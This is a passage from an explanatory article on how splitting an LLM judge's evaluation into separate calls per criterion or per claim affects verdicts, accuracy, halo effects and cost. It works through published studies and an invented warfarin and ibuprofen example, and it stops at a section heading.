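# Does splitting a judgment across separate model calls change what gets judged?

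## What it means to split a judgment

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. These models produce far more answers, reports and computer code than people have time to check, so developers hand much of the checking to a language model, either a different one or the one that produced the work. The checking model receives a piece of work and instructions about what to look for, and it returns a verdict. It is usually called a judge, a word that also covers a person doing the same job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats for judging: scoring a single answer, picking the better of two, and rating an answer against a reference answer.

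A model can judge something in a single call, or a developer can split the work across several calls and combine the results into a verdict. Splitting can make the judgment more careful, add mistakes or subtly change which question gets answered, depending on what happens in each call.

### Calls and what passes between them

A call is one request to a model. The model can use only what it learned in training and the text in that request, which is the call's context. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic tells developers in *Using the Messages API* to send the whole conversation again every time. Both companies also offer to store conversations for developers, but the earlier text still has to enter the new request, and OpenAI bills for it as input.

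Two calls share no information about the work being judged except what someone passes from one to the other. They do share the model, so a gap in its knowledge will affect both calls, just as it would if one person were asked twice with no memory of the first time. Mistakes that judges share more often than chance would produce are called correlated errors.

A holistic judgment is one overall verdict on a question such as "Is this a good answer?" Decomposition breaks that question into sub-questions, most commonly with a rubric, which is a list of the qualities or requirements (criteria) that the work should meet. A rubric made up of yes/no questions is a checklist. In a joint judgment, the judge goes through the whole rubric in a single call and returns a separate verdict on each criterion. Judgments are isolated when each criterion gets its own call, in which the judge sees and decides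 only that criterion. A joint judgment is therefore decomposed but not split across calls, which is easy to overlook when comparing results. Both methods need an aggregation rule to combine the partial verdicts into a final one. The rule might require every criterion to pass, require a majority to pass, or take a weighted sum of the verdicts.

### Four ways to split

Splitting by criterion gives each call the whole piece of work and a different question about it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to use this in training on open-ended medical and scientific questions. The judge gets the question, the answer and one criterion, writes a short critique, and then says true or false. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward for the answering model is the sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria divided by the sum of all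 the positive weights.

Splitting by claim or step instead divides the material being judged. *Thomson* (2026) applies a method called DeCE to answers about the law. One workflow extracts the factual elements from the answer and checks each against a reference. A second workflow, with its own prompts, derives a list of requirements from the reference material alone and checks whether the answer meets them. Judges can also check a long argument one step at a time, with none of them seeing the whole. Researchers call this idea factored cognition.

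Other systems divide the judging into stages that run in order. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at the AI conference AAAI-26 that produced an AI review of every main-track paper that reached the full review phase. The system assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five successive stages, then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Each stage received the prompts and results of all the earlier ones, so the stages were far from independent.

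A judgment can also be split by role. Anthropic sells a code-review tool in which several agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own) examine a proposed change to a program in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks their findings against how the code behaves and throws out false alarms. The roles can be opposed, as in debate, where two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge.

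Real systems mix these ways of splitting. The code-review tool splits by role and then adds a stage, and DeCE combines a check on claims with a check on requirements.

### A reply about two medicines

In an invented example, a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The chatbot replies, "Ibuprofen relieves pain and swelling. It can irritate the stomach, so many people take it with food. Warfarin helps to prevent blood clots. People who take warfarin need regular blood tests to check the dose."

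Every sentence in the reply is true, but the reply omits that the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested language models and clinical AI tools on real requests from doctors for specialist advice, and found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

A single call that asks whether the reply is good could pass or fail it. This interaction very likely appeared in the model's training data, and if the model considers it, the reply fails. Otherwise the model has no obvious reason to object, since the reply's four sentences are accurate and clearly worded.

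The reply gets a perfect score when its claims are checked separately. Each of the four calls checks one sentence and finds it true, but none checks whether anything is missing. Checking the reply against a list of requirements, like the one in DeCE's second workflow, would reveal the omission, provided the reference mentions bleeding.

When a judgment is split by criterion, the verdict depends on which criteria are listed and how their results are combined. If the criteria are accuracy, clarity and courtesy, the reply passes all three. If a fourth is added, "warns about the risk of bleeding", the reply fails it. The reply then fails overall if every criterion must pass, but still passes under majority rule, three to one. With equal weights it gets 75%, which looks like a fairly good score.

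Splitting the judgment into stages can make the omission harder or easier to detect. If the first call reduces the reply to a list of claims and the second call receives only that list, the second call may not include the patient's question. If the first call instead writes down what a safe reply would have to say, before any call receives the actual reply, comparing the two will probably reveal the missing warning.

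*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes an agent in the role of OmissionDetector, with instructions to find even the smallest omission that could do a patient the slightest harm. That agent would very probably flag the warfarin reply. It might well flag a good reply too, since there is nearly always more to say about a medicine.

### Two expectations

People who favour splitting expect it to make the judge more diligent. They reason that a judge can't neglect the bleeding risk if one of its calls asks only about that. *Prosa* (Malaquias et al., 2026) argues that a holistic score makes the judge combine many dimensions into one number, which requires a strong judge and hides the reasoning, and that a verdict on one criterion is simpler to obtain. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that a single score does little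 to help diagnose what went wrong.

One might instead expect splitting to lose context and compound mistakes. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trains judges to give each criterion the same verdict alongside other criteria as they give it in isolation, yet it acknowledges that related criteria may supply useful context to one another. Claims can do the same. In the medicines reply, the statement that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach is routine on its own but worrying next to the word "warfarin". Mistakes also add up when an output must pass every check. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate that if ten independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, only about 60% of good outputs pass all ten (0.95^10).

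Both expectations can be true. The same ten calls could catch the missing warning and also reject four of every ten good replies.

### What else changes with the split

Splitting a judgment usually changes the wording of the question, the context, the amount of computation and the way the verdicts are combined, all at the same time, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

The wording matters most in the medicines case, where "Is this reply good?" becomes "Does it warn about the risk of bleeding?" Whoever wrote the second question already knew about the interaction. If the split judge then catches the missing warning, much of the credit may belong to that person. The same question inside one long call might have worked just as well.

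Splitting a judgment also gives each call less context. A call on one criterion leaves out the other criteria, and a call on one claim may leave out the patient's question and the rest of the reply as well.

Splitting a judgment tends to increase computation because the model reasons separately in each call. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three language-model judges evaluate the same material both one criterion at a time and with whole rubrics. Judging one criterion at a time took 5,003 requests per judge, compared with 1,021 for whole rubrics. It also roughly doubled the reasoning text from one judge and increased it by about half for the other two. Better results from separate calls might therefore come from the extra reasoning.

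Changing how a judge's answers are combined can change the outcome even when the answers stay the same. In a task that graded reports on cloud computing security, Asgari and colleagues kept a judge's answers to a set of model-written checks fixed and changed only the rule for combining them. The share of correct reports that passed was 5.6% when every check had to pass and 69.4% when one failed check was allowed.

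Comparisons outside the laboratory often change more than the split itself. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of proposed code changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the new tool. The tool also adds several agents and a verification step and, according to Anthropic, costs more, so the rise can't be attributed to separate roles. The measure also counts comments whether or not they are correct.

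A medical benchmark shows how misleading such a gap can be. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored chatbot replies to clinical questions with two judges. One followed a structured protocol written by a physician and found harmful omissions in 551 replies. The other found none in 477 of those replies (86.6%). This gap can't be attributed to structure alone, because the judges were different models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and scored omissions by different rules. When two physicians graded a sample of replies using the second judge's rubric, they agreed with that judge at least about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras concludes that the rubric caused the second judge to miss the omissions, and that a better judge using the same rubric would miss them too.

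A fair test of separation would keep the model, the criterion texts, the work being judged and the aggregation rule the same, and vary only whether the criteria share a call. Rao and Callison-Burch come fairly close, with identical criterion wording in both conditions, but the general instructions and the amount of reasoning differed. The whole-rubric runs also took place eight days later, and the model names don't rule out an update in between.

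### Changed verdicts, changed accuracy, changed standard

Suppose the test is fair and the results still differ. There are three separate things this could mean, and studies often run them together.

The verdicts may have changed by chance, because language models are partly random and can return different verdicts on identical requests. The rerun baseline is how often that happens. Differences between the verdicts from one call and those from several mean little unless they occur more often than the baseline. Rao and Callison-Burch measured both rates, resending about a tenth of the whole-rubric requests to get the baseline.

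| Judge | Verdicts that differ between one criterion per call and the whole rubric | Verdicts that differ when the same whole-rubric request goes out again |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Nearly a quarter of Luna's verdicts differed between the two ways of judging, but the last column shows that more than half of that disagreement is about what a plain rerun produces. A real difference remains. On the resent portion alone, the two ways of judging disagreed more often than the reruns did, by 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points respectively, though the eight-day gap could explain part of this.

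Changed verdicts aren't necessarily more or less accurate. In 27 comparisons, covering the same three judges and nine sets of material, putting the whole rubric in one call raised accuracy against human labels in 13, lowered it in 11 and left it exactly equal in 3. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer pattern, with joint judgment less accurate than isolated judgment in seven of eight settings, and smaller effects on the larger of their two judges. Their labels came from a majority vote among three stronger language models, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch used human labels. Accuracy is always measured against particular labels, so if the people labelling the medicines reply had been asked only whether its statements were true, a judge that passed it would count as accurate.

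The remaining possibility is that the judge now measures a different quality. In the cloud-security task, Asgari and colleagues asked three judges for a free-form verdict, without a rubric, on reports that left out an important finding. The judges passed between 75% and 100% of those reports. The paper says, "Nothing asked the judge to check completeness". The judge that had passed all of the incomplete reports caught every one when it was given six hand-written checks.

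A checklist can also be stricter than human annotators. Of the answers that annotators had marked as faithful to their sources, only 41% passed when they had to meet each of ten general checks, but 75% passed when the same checks were written as a paragraph and the judge gave one overall verdict. Several checks forbade any inference beyond what the source directly stated, while the annotators accepted a little. The judge saw the whole checklist at once, so new questions and a new aggregation rule were enough to change the standard without separate calls.

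*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to detect such a change. It uses two kinds of small edit to a text: those that leave the correct verdict as it was, and those that alter it. A sound judge should keep its verdict after the first kind and change it after the second. Chen and colleagues describe a judge that does the former but often fails to do the latter as "reliable, and measuring something else". They tested seven judges on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdicts on about 94% of the first kind of edit, they changed them on only 32% of the second.

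The same test works on the medicines reply if we add the sentence "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding." This fixes the reply's most important fault, so a judge of its safety should change its verdict. A claim-by-claim check passes the reply both times, because all four sentences are true before the addition and all five are true after it. The check would give the same results on every rerun, and its verdict on each sentence would match the correct label.

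## Scoring several criteria in one call or in separate calls

Chen and colleagues edited the work to test whether a verdict follows the quality it should track. One can also keep the work the same and change only the other criteria on the judge's list. Suppose a judge decides that the medicines reply fails the criterion "warns about the risk of bleeding". Adding criteria about clarity and courtesy to the same call shouldn't change that decision, because neither affects whether the reply contains the warning.

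*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* turns this into a condition that an ideal judge would satisfy. Write M(c, R)[r] for the verdict of judge M on criterion r when the judge reads conversation c together with rubric R. For any two rubrics R and R′ that both contain r, the condition is

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

One of the two rubrics can contain only r, so a judge that satisfies the condition gives the same verdicts in a joint call as in separate calls. A developer using such a judge can choose between joint and separate calls based on cost. Any failure of the condition is called rubric interference.

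### Four ways to disturb a rubric

The paper tests the condition by changing the rubric in four ways while keeping the conversation and the target criterion fixed. Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on the same criterion judged within the full rubric. Subsetting compares verdicts under a small set of criteria with verdicts under a larger set that contains it, to see whether interference builds up as the list grows. Reordering shuffles the same criteria. Noise injection adds criteria written for unrelated conversations, which a judge should be able to ignore.

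The judges were four open-weight models, three sizes of Qwen3 and one of Llama 3.1. They scored items from three datasets. HealthBench has medical conversations, each with its own list of yes/no criteria. ResearchQA has answers to scientific questions, with each criterion scored from 0 to 4. FLASK uses the same three criteria for every answer.

On HealthBench, the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in isolated and joint mode 88.7% of the time. All the verdicts for a conversation matched in only 36% of conversations, because a conversation can have as many as ten verdicts and one change is enough to prevent a full match. If ten verdicts each matched independently with probability 0.887, all ten would match about 30% of the time (0.887^10), so 36% is roughly what we would expect if the changes were scattered independently.

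Chance explains little of the remaining 11%. When the same judgments were rerun with different random seeds, each model's judgments matched across runs at least 98% of the time. This consistency is partly due to the settings, since the judges in the paper always picked the most likely next word. The reruns by Rao and Callison-Burch showed that commercial judges are less consistent in ordinary use.

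Setting the tests side by side is more revealing than the 36%. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Change to the rubric | HealthBench: verdicts that stayed the same | HealthBench: conversations with no change at all | ResearchQA: scores that stayed the same | ResearchQA: answers with no change at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one criterion to the full rubric | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
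| Same criteria in a different order | 90.0% | 41.7% | 74.0% | 22.0% |
| Unrelated criteria added | 89.2% | 42.0% | 72.6% | 20.0% |

Shuffling the list of criteria changes almost as many verdicts as moving from separate calls to a joint one, even though it gives the judge no new information. Much of the interference may therefore come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt, rather than from a particular criterion. A joint call also has no single verdict to compare with the isolated one, because its verdict can change with the order of the criteria.

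With yes/no criteria, most of the interference came from adding a second criterion to the call, and longer lists added little. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's joint verdicts matched its isolated ones 89.5% of the time with two criteria in the call, 88.2% with four and 88.4% with eight. A developer who sends criteria in pairs to be safe therefore gains little over sending eight. List length mattered more with finer scales. On ResearchQA, agreement fell from 83.7% with two criteria to 76.0% with eight, and the average gap between isolated and joint scores grew from 0.20 to 0.36 points.

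In one FLASK item, the task was to fill in a blank about managing ethical issues in companies, and the answer was "business ethics management", with no citation. Judging the criteria in separate calls, Qwen3-14B gave 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. In a joint call, it gave 4, 2 and 4. Its separate comment on factuality said the concept was accurate but lacked a source, while its joint comment said the answer offered no evidence at all. Both sets of scores total ten, so a developer who looked only at totals would miss the change.

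In a joint call, unlike a separate one, the judge also reads its own comments on earlier criteria. The paper measured attention, the weights that govern how much each earlier piece of text feeds into the next word, in ten ResearchQA samples. While writing about the second criterion, Qwen3-14B put about 17% of its attention on what it had just written about the first. Attention only hints at influence, but this result is consistent with one verdict depending on another.

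The paper's remedy is to train the judge on its own isolated judgments. The judge first writes one evaluation covering all the criteria. A slowly updated copy of the same model then processes the passage on each criterion with only that criterion in its context, and training moves the judge's word probabilities in that passage towards the copy's. This requires no human labels. The share of fully matching answers rose from 22% to 59% for the smallest Qwen3 model on ResearchQA, but stayed at 36% for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench.

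### Whether accuracy moves too

Interference would matter less if the changed verdicts were as accurate as the originals. The comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch is the best evidence on this, because it tested newer commercial judges against human labels. Switching between one call and separate calls changed verdicts more often than rerunning the same setup did, but accuracy rose about as often as it fell.

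With 27 comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. After Rao and Callison-Burch corrected for that, two changes remained significant. Both were on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, where whole-rubric judging raised accuracy by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two losses of similar size, one on answers to long-form questions and one on general assistant replies, were not significant after the correction. Without the essays, whole-rubric judging changed overall accuracy by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, none of them distinguishable from zero.

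Even the gain on the essays was modest. Luna matched the level human raters gave on 14% of its verdicts when it judged one criterion per call, and on 20% when it judged the whole rubric in one call. Individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues about 51% of the time. Luna marked the essays far too low in both setups, by an average of 1.28 levels with separate calls and 1.05 with joint ones.

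The gain was also uneven across traits. Luna's accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax and from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion, its best trait. Accuracy varied less between traits as a result. We would expect this if judging the traits together drew their scores towards a common level, although accuracy figures alone can't establish that.

### Halo

Psychologists call such a pull the halo effect. In 1920 Edward Thorndike described how people who rate others on several qualities let a general impression colour all of the ratings. The effect explains much of the advice to judge criteria separately. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe a software framework that gives every criterion its own call by default. They cite Thorndike as a reason for this default, along with Stureborg and colleagues, who reported related effects in the language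 models of 2024.

Halo is hard to measure because students who argue well also tend to have good grammar, so their marks for argument and grammar would correlate even with a perfect judge. Halo is only the correlation that the work's real qualities don't explain.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) estimated that leftover in an audit of essay scoring. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, then had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on five competencies. Eleven also marked 1,400 essays in English, but the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable before that part began. Each model marked each of its essays at least three times.

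The method starts with a statistical model that predicts each mark from what the essay, the judge and the competency generally contribute:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here P_k is the probability of a mark in category k, θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the competency's difficulty, ρ a small adjustment for which repetition it was, and τ_k how hard it is to reach category k from the one below. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted one. If a judge overrates an essay as a whole, and this raises the marks for grammar, argument and everything else, the essay's residuals will be high together. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals across the ten pairs of competencies.

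The adjustment greatly reduces the correlations between competency marks. Before it, they ranged from .48 to .79 across the judges and stood at .64 in the human reference. The residual correlations ranged from .15 to .49, with an average of .26. Sunkavalli attributes most of the raw correlation to real links between the skills, so correlated sub-scores alone don't show that a judge has a halo effect.

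Separate calls lowered the median residual correlation from .31 to .16 when six of the cheaper models marked 125 of the Portuguese essays again, with one call for each competency. Five of the six models improved. Sunkavalli added this part after registering the study and labels it exploratory. The models had too little room to write out any reasoning before giving a mark, and a judge that reasoned through each competency might behave differently whether it scored them together or separately.

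The fall from .31 to .16 is good evidence that the marks became more independent, but it doesn't show whether they became more accurate. Random error weakens the correlations between marks, just as reducing the halo effect does, and each of the five separate calls has its own random error.

It would be natural to assume that models are worse than people in this respect, and the planned comparison seemed to say so. The judges' average of .26 exceeded the .15 of trained human raters by just over the margin that Sunkavalli had set. But the judges' figure came from the Portuguese essays and the human one from English essays with different criteria. When Sunkavalli had models and people score the same traits of the same English essays, the order reversed:

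| Set of English essays | Median residual correlation among the models | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters on either set. But the human figures were between .00 and .26 when Sunkavalli analyzed the human marks alone, and rose to between .36 and .59 only because the models' marks were included in the same analysis. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained raters, and regards the question as unresolved. Because the estimates depend so much on which marks are analyzed together, there is also reason to trust the direction of the fall from .31 to .16 more than its exact size.

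### Whether judges overlook criteria

A halo effect occurs when a judge looks at every criterion but lets one impression colour the rest. The diligence argument is instead that a judge with a long list skips some items or barely checks them.

Current judges rarely skip a criterion outright when the list is short. In the whole-rubric runs by Rao and Callison-Burch, three judges had to return about 15,000 verdicts on rubrics of up to ten criteria. Only one verdict was missing, apart from those lost to a handful of failed requests. The judges had to fill in a form with an entry for each criterion, which makes it hard to leave one out. They could still have assessed some criteria superficially, and they wrote less reasoning per criterion than in separate calls.

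The strongest result in favour of separate calls comes from *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether judges can tell if an answer obeyed each part of an instruction. Two judges scored the same items both with the whole checklist in one call and with one criterion per call. *RUBRICEVAL* reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones, so a judge that passes everything gets 50%.

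| Judge | Whole checklist in one call | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons before the verdict | 70.4% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons before the verdict | 69.9% | 77.4% |

Separate calls do better by 7 to 12 points. Writing out reasons helps by a similar amount in both modes, and Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better with the whole checklist and reasons than with separate calls and no reasons. Pan and colleagues suggest that a judge is more likely to miss some criteria when it has to verify many at once, but they don't test that explanation.

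Pan and colleagues built their benchmark in a way that favours separate calls. They first had four models, including GPT-4.1, judge whole checklists, and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The remaining criteria are therefore ones on which whole-checklist judging is already unreliable. The same four models then judged these criteria one at a time, with reasons, and wherever they now agreed, their verdict became the label for the easier part of the benchmark. On that part, GPT-4.1 scored 95.7% with separate calls and reasons, against 79.8% with the whole checklist, but in separate calls it was largely repeating verdicts that had helped to set the labels.

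In the harder part, where two stronger models settled the disputes, the advantage of separate calls shrinks to 4 or 5 points when the judges give reasons. It reverses for one kind of instruction, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model for a whole conversation. On these, GPT-4.1 reached about 67% with the whole checklist and 63% with separate calls, and Qwen2.5-32B reached about 64% and 58%.

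Zhang and colleagues also found separate calls more accurate, but they too took their labels from other models. Rao and Callison-Burch used human labels and found no such advantage. That may be because model labels favor one way of judging, or because Rao and Callison-Burch used newer judges that by default reason before answering. Nobody has yet varied the labels and the judges independently, but a developer with a current judge has less reason to expect a gain of 7 to 12 points.

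Research on how well models follow many instructions while writing provides indirect evidence. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews this work, including IFScale, which asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given words. At 500 words, the best models scored 68%, and most of the errors were omissions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules for a piece of writing. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that obeyed all of them.

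Models clearly drop instructions when given enough of them. But requiring a perfect reply is a harsh standard, since a model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow all of them less than 2% of the time. Most rubrics are also much shorter. HealthBench conversations have about 11 criteria on average and 32 at most. In IFScale, models given few instructions neglected later ones no more than earlier ones, and the bias against later instructions was strongest at 150 to 200. Checking a finished text also differs from writing one, because the judge can take the criteria one at a time and doesn't have to satisfy them all with the same words.

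*When Instructions Multiply* (2025), by Harada and colleagues, sets writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions, which is closer to the size of a real rubric. A program can check each instruction. Kutomanov reports that with ten instructions, a judge model put the success rate at 65.7% and the program put it at 21.3%, so the judge must have missed many violations. Some of the instructions concern things like word counts, though, which a model can get wrong even when it checks carefully. Asking about the word count in a separate call would fix errors caused by inattention, but not errors in counting.

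### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

An isolated verdict can be consistently wrong, though much of the research treats it as the standard and any departure from it as an error. In Sunkavalli's audit, averaging repeated calls made the marks more stable but no closer to the human ones. Judges with less halo were not necessarily more accurate either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed less halo than Llama 3.3 70B (a residual correlation of .20, compared with .38), but it marked essays 189 points out of 1,000 below the human reference, while Llama averaged only 30 points above it.

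The interference paper contains evidence of its own against treating isolation as the truth. It compares its judges' HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that serves as an outside reference:

| Judge, before training | Isolated verdicts that match GPT-4.1 | Joint verdicts that match GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 79.5% |
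| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 81.5% |

For the two smallest judges, joint verdicts were closer than isolated ones to those of the reference, GPT-4.1. Training Qwen3-8B to match its isolated verdicts made it more consistent but lowered its joint agreement with GPT-4.1 from 77.3% to 73.1%. The same training raised Llama-3.1-8B's agreement from 72.6% to 75.5% and barely changed that of the two larger models. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so these results don't settle which mode is right, but they show that a model can become more consistent while agreeing less with a better judge.

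Other criteria in the same call can also improve a verdict by supplying information the judge lacks. Suppose the rubric for the medicines reply includes "gives advice that is safe for this patient". If that criterion is scored in its own call, a weak judge might pass the reply, since taking ibuprofen with food is common advice. If the call also includes "warns about the risk of bleeding", that criterion points to the danger, and the judge is more likely to fail the reply on safety as well. This breaks the invariance condition but improves the verdict. A developer who wants separate calls can keep the benefit by writing the missing information into the criterion, as in "gives advice that is safe for a patient on warfarin, who is at risk of bleeding".

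Marks on different criteria should also correlate to some extent, because one flaw can lower several of them. A reply that leaves out the bleeding warning deserves low marks for safety, completeness and usefulness to this patient, and a judge whose marks on the three were unrelated would be making mistakes. Detecting real halo requires replies that are good on one criterion and bad on another. *Autorubric* includes a set of 100 invented chatbot conversations built partly on this principle, in which some replies read naturally but are factually wrong. A judge that gives such a reply a low mark for naturalness is letting the factual error affect an unrelated mark. Scoring a set like this both in one call and in separate calls would test for halo more directly than comparing correlations.

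### What separate calls cost

Judging one criterion at a time costs more, but the cost rises much less than the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch sent 4.9 times as many requests this way and paid 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. For about 5,000 verdicts, Gemini, the most expensive of the three, cost $20.59 with separate calls and $11.52 with combined calls.

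Most of the cost comes from the judge's output, which includes reasons for every criterion in either mode. Providers also discount an opening passage that a recent request has already used, which is known as prompt caching. Without this discount, Luna's separate calls would have cost 2.36 times as much as its joint calls. The cost difference tends to grow with the length of the rubric. On dialogues with ten criteria each, Gemini's separate calls required ten times as many requests and cost 2.47 times as much as its joint calls.

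The order of the text in each request affects the cost of separate calls. Rao and Callison-Burch placed the criterion before the work, so the discount covered little beyond the general instructions, and Luna's provider charged for the work in full nearly every time. Requests that put the work first and the criterion last would share a much longer opening. This would save the most on a long report with many criteria, where the provider would otherwise charge full price for the report in every call.

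Joint calls have a small disadvantage, which is that one failed request can lose several verdicts. Nine of DeepSeek's separate requests failed, losing nine verdicts, whereas five failed whole-rubric requests lost 24.

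## Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim-by-claim checking splits the answer rather than the list of criteria, so a model call may include only one sentence of a long reply, or one fact from that sentence. Developers use it mainly to check factual accuracy, because a long answer can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false, and a single verdict gives readers little idea of which to trust.

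### From an answer to a score

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. A model extracts the factual claims from the answer as a list of short statements.
2. A model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. In the medicines reply, "It can irritate the stomach" becomes "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach". Researchers call this decontextualisation.
3. A search tool looks for passages that bear on the claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the open web.
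4. A judge reads the claim and the passages, and decides whether the passages support the claim.
5. A rule turns the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the procedure its best-known form. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people and checked the results against Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 facts on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones, so even a verdict on each sentence would have been too coarse. The score of an answer y is

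f(y) = (1/|A|) Σ s(a)

where A is the list of claims in y, and s(a) is 1 if the source supports claim a and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it answers. When people did the checking, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It gives a language model one claim at a time, together with passages from Wikipedia, and prompts it to judge whether the claim is true or false. Human checkers gave the biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, a score of 42.5%. ChatGPT as judge gave them 82.1% without the passages and 47.6% with them.

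The best automatic variant for each model came within two points of the human score, but individual verdicts can be wrong even when the total is close, because wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out. ChatGPT judged single claims better than a small Llama-based judge did, but its totals were often further off because most of its mistakes were wrong passes.

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), SAFE breaks a long answer into atomic facts, then searches Google for evidence on each fact and rates it individually. Later systems don't always judge claims separately. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) checks answers to veterinary questions by sending all the claims from one passage to the judge in a single call.

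### An omission leaves nothing to check

Extraction might turn the four sentences of the medicines reply into six claims, and a search would find support for all six, so f(y) = 6/6. The reply leaves out the warning about bleeding, so the warning isn't in the list A, and every later step works from that list. The search may still turn up the warning, since a page about ibuprofen and stomach irritation could easily mention warfarin. But the judge only has to decide whether the page supports the claim about the stomach, so it would still mark that claim as supported.

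Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore measures precision, the share of an answer's claims that are right, but not recall, the share of the needed information that the answer includes. They give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision even though it explains how she lost her place in the line of succession and leaves out how she regained it and became queen.

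A reply can also score higher by saying less. If the chatbot adds the bleeding warning but gets a detail about blood tests wrong, seven of the reply's eight claims are supported and it scores 87.5%, less than the dangerous version without the warning. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims next to the score. That would expose a model that says very little, but not the problem with the medicines reply, which is of ordinary length.

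Giving important claims more weight doesn't help with missing claims either. VETSCORE has a model rate each claim from 1 to 5 for how much harm it could do if it were wrong, then raises the rating to the power 2.426, so that claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. An answer with four supported claims rated 1 and an unsupported claim about dosage rated 5 scores 80% if every claim counts equally, but about 7% under VETSCORE. This is a sensible correction for errors in the answer, but the medicines reply still scores 100% because a missing claim has no rating.

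Another idea is to extract the claims an answer implies as well as those it states. A patient who asked whether the two drugs go together might well take this reply as a yes, which implies the claim "It is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin", and a search would quickly refute that claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier dataset, ClaimDecomp, that includes such implied claims. But its creators derived them from justifications that journalists had already written, so someone had noticed what was implied before the splitting began.

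The more common remedy is to make a second list from something other than the answer. DeCE, the method for legal answers, draws a list of requirements from an expert's reference answer, and its recall is the share of them that the judged answer meets. In *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025) compared DeCE's scores with legal experts' ratings of 100 answers. DeCE's combined score, which weights recall more than precision, correlated at 0.78 with the experts' ratings, versus 0.35 for a judge that gave one overall score.

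The experts scored precision and recall separately, which favours DeCE over methods that give a single score. But that can't be the whole explanation, because two other methods also reported precision and recall, used the same judge model and reference answers, and reached only 0.48 and 0.42. DeCE's recall tracked the experts' scores better than its precision did (0.80 versus 0.69). A lawyer can often cite a valid case that the reference answer doesn't mention, and the precision check would count it as unsupported.

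### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

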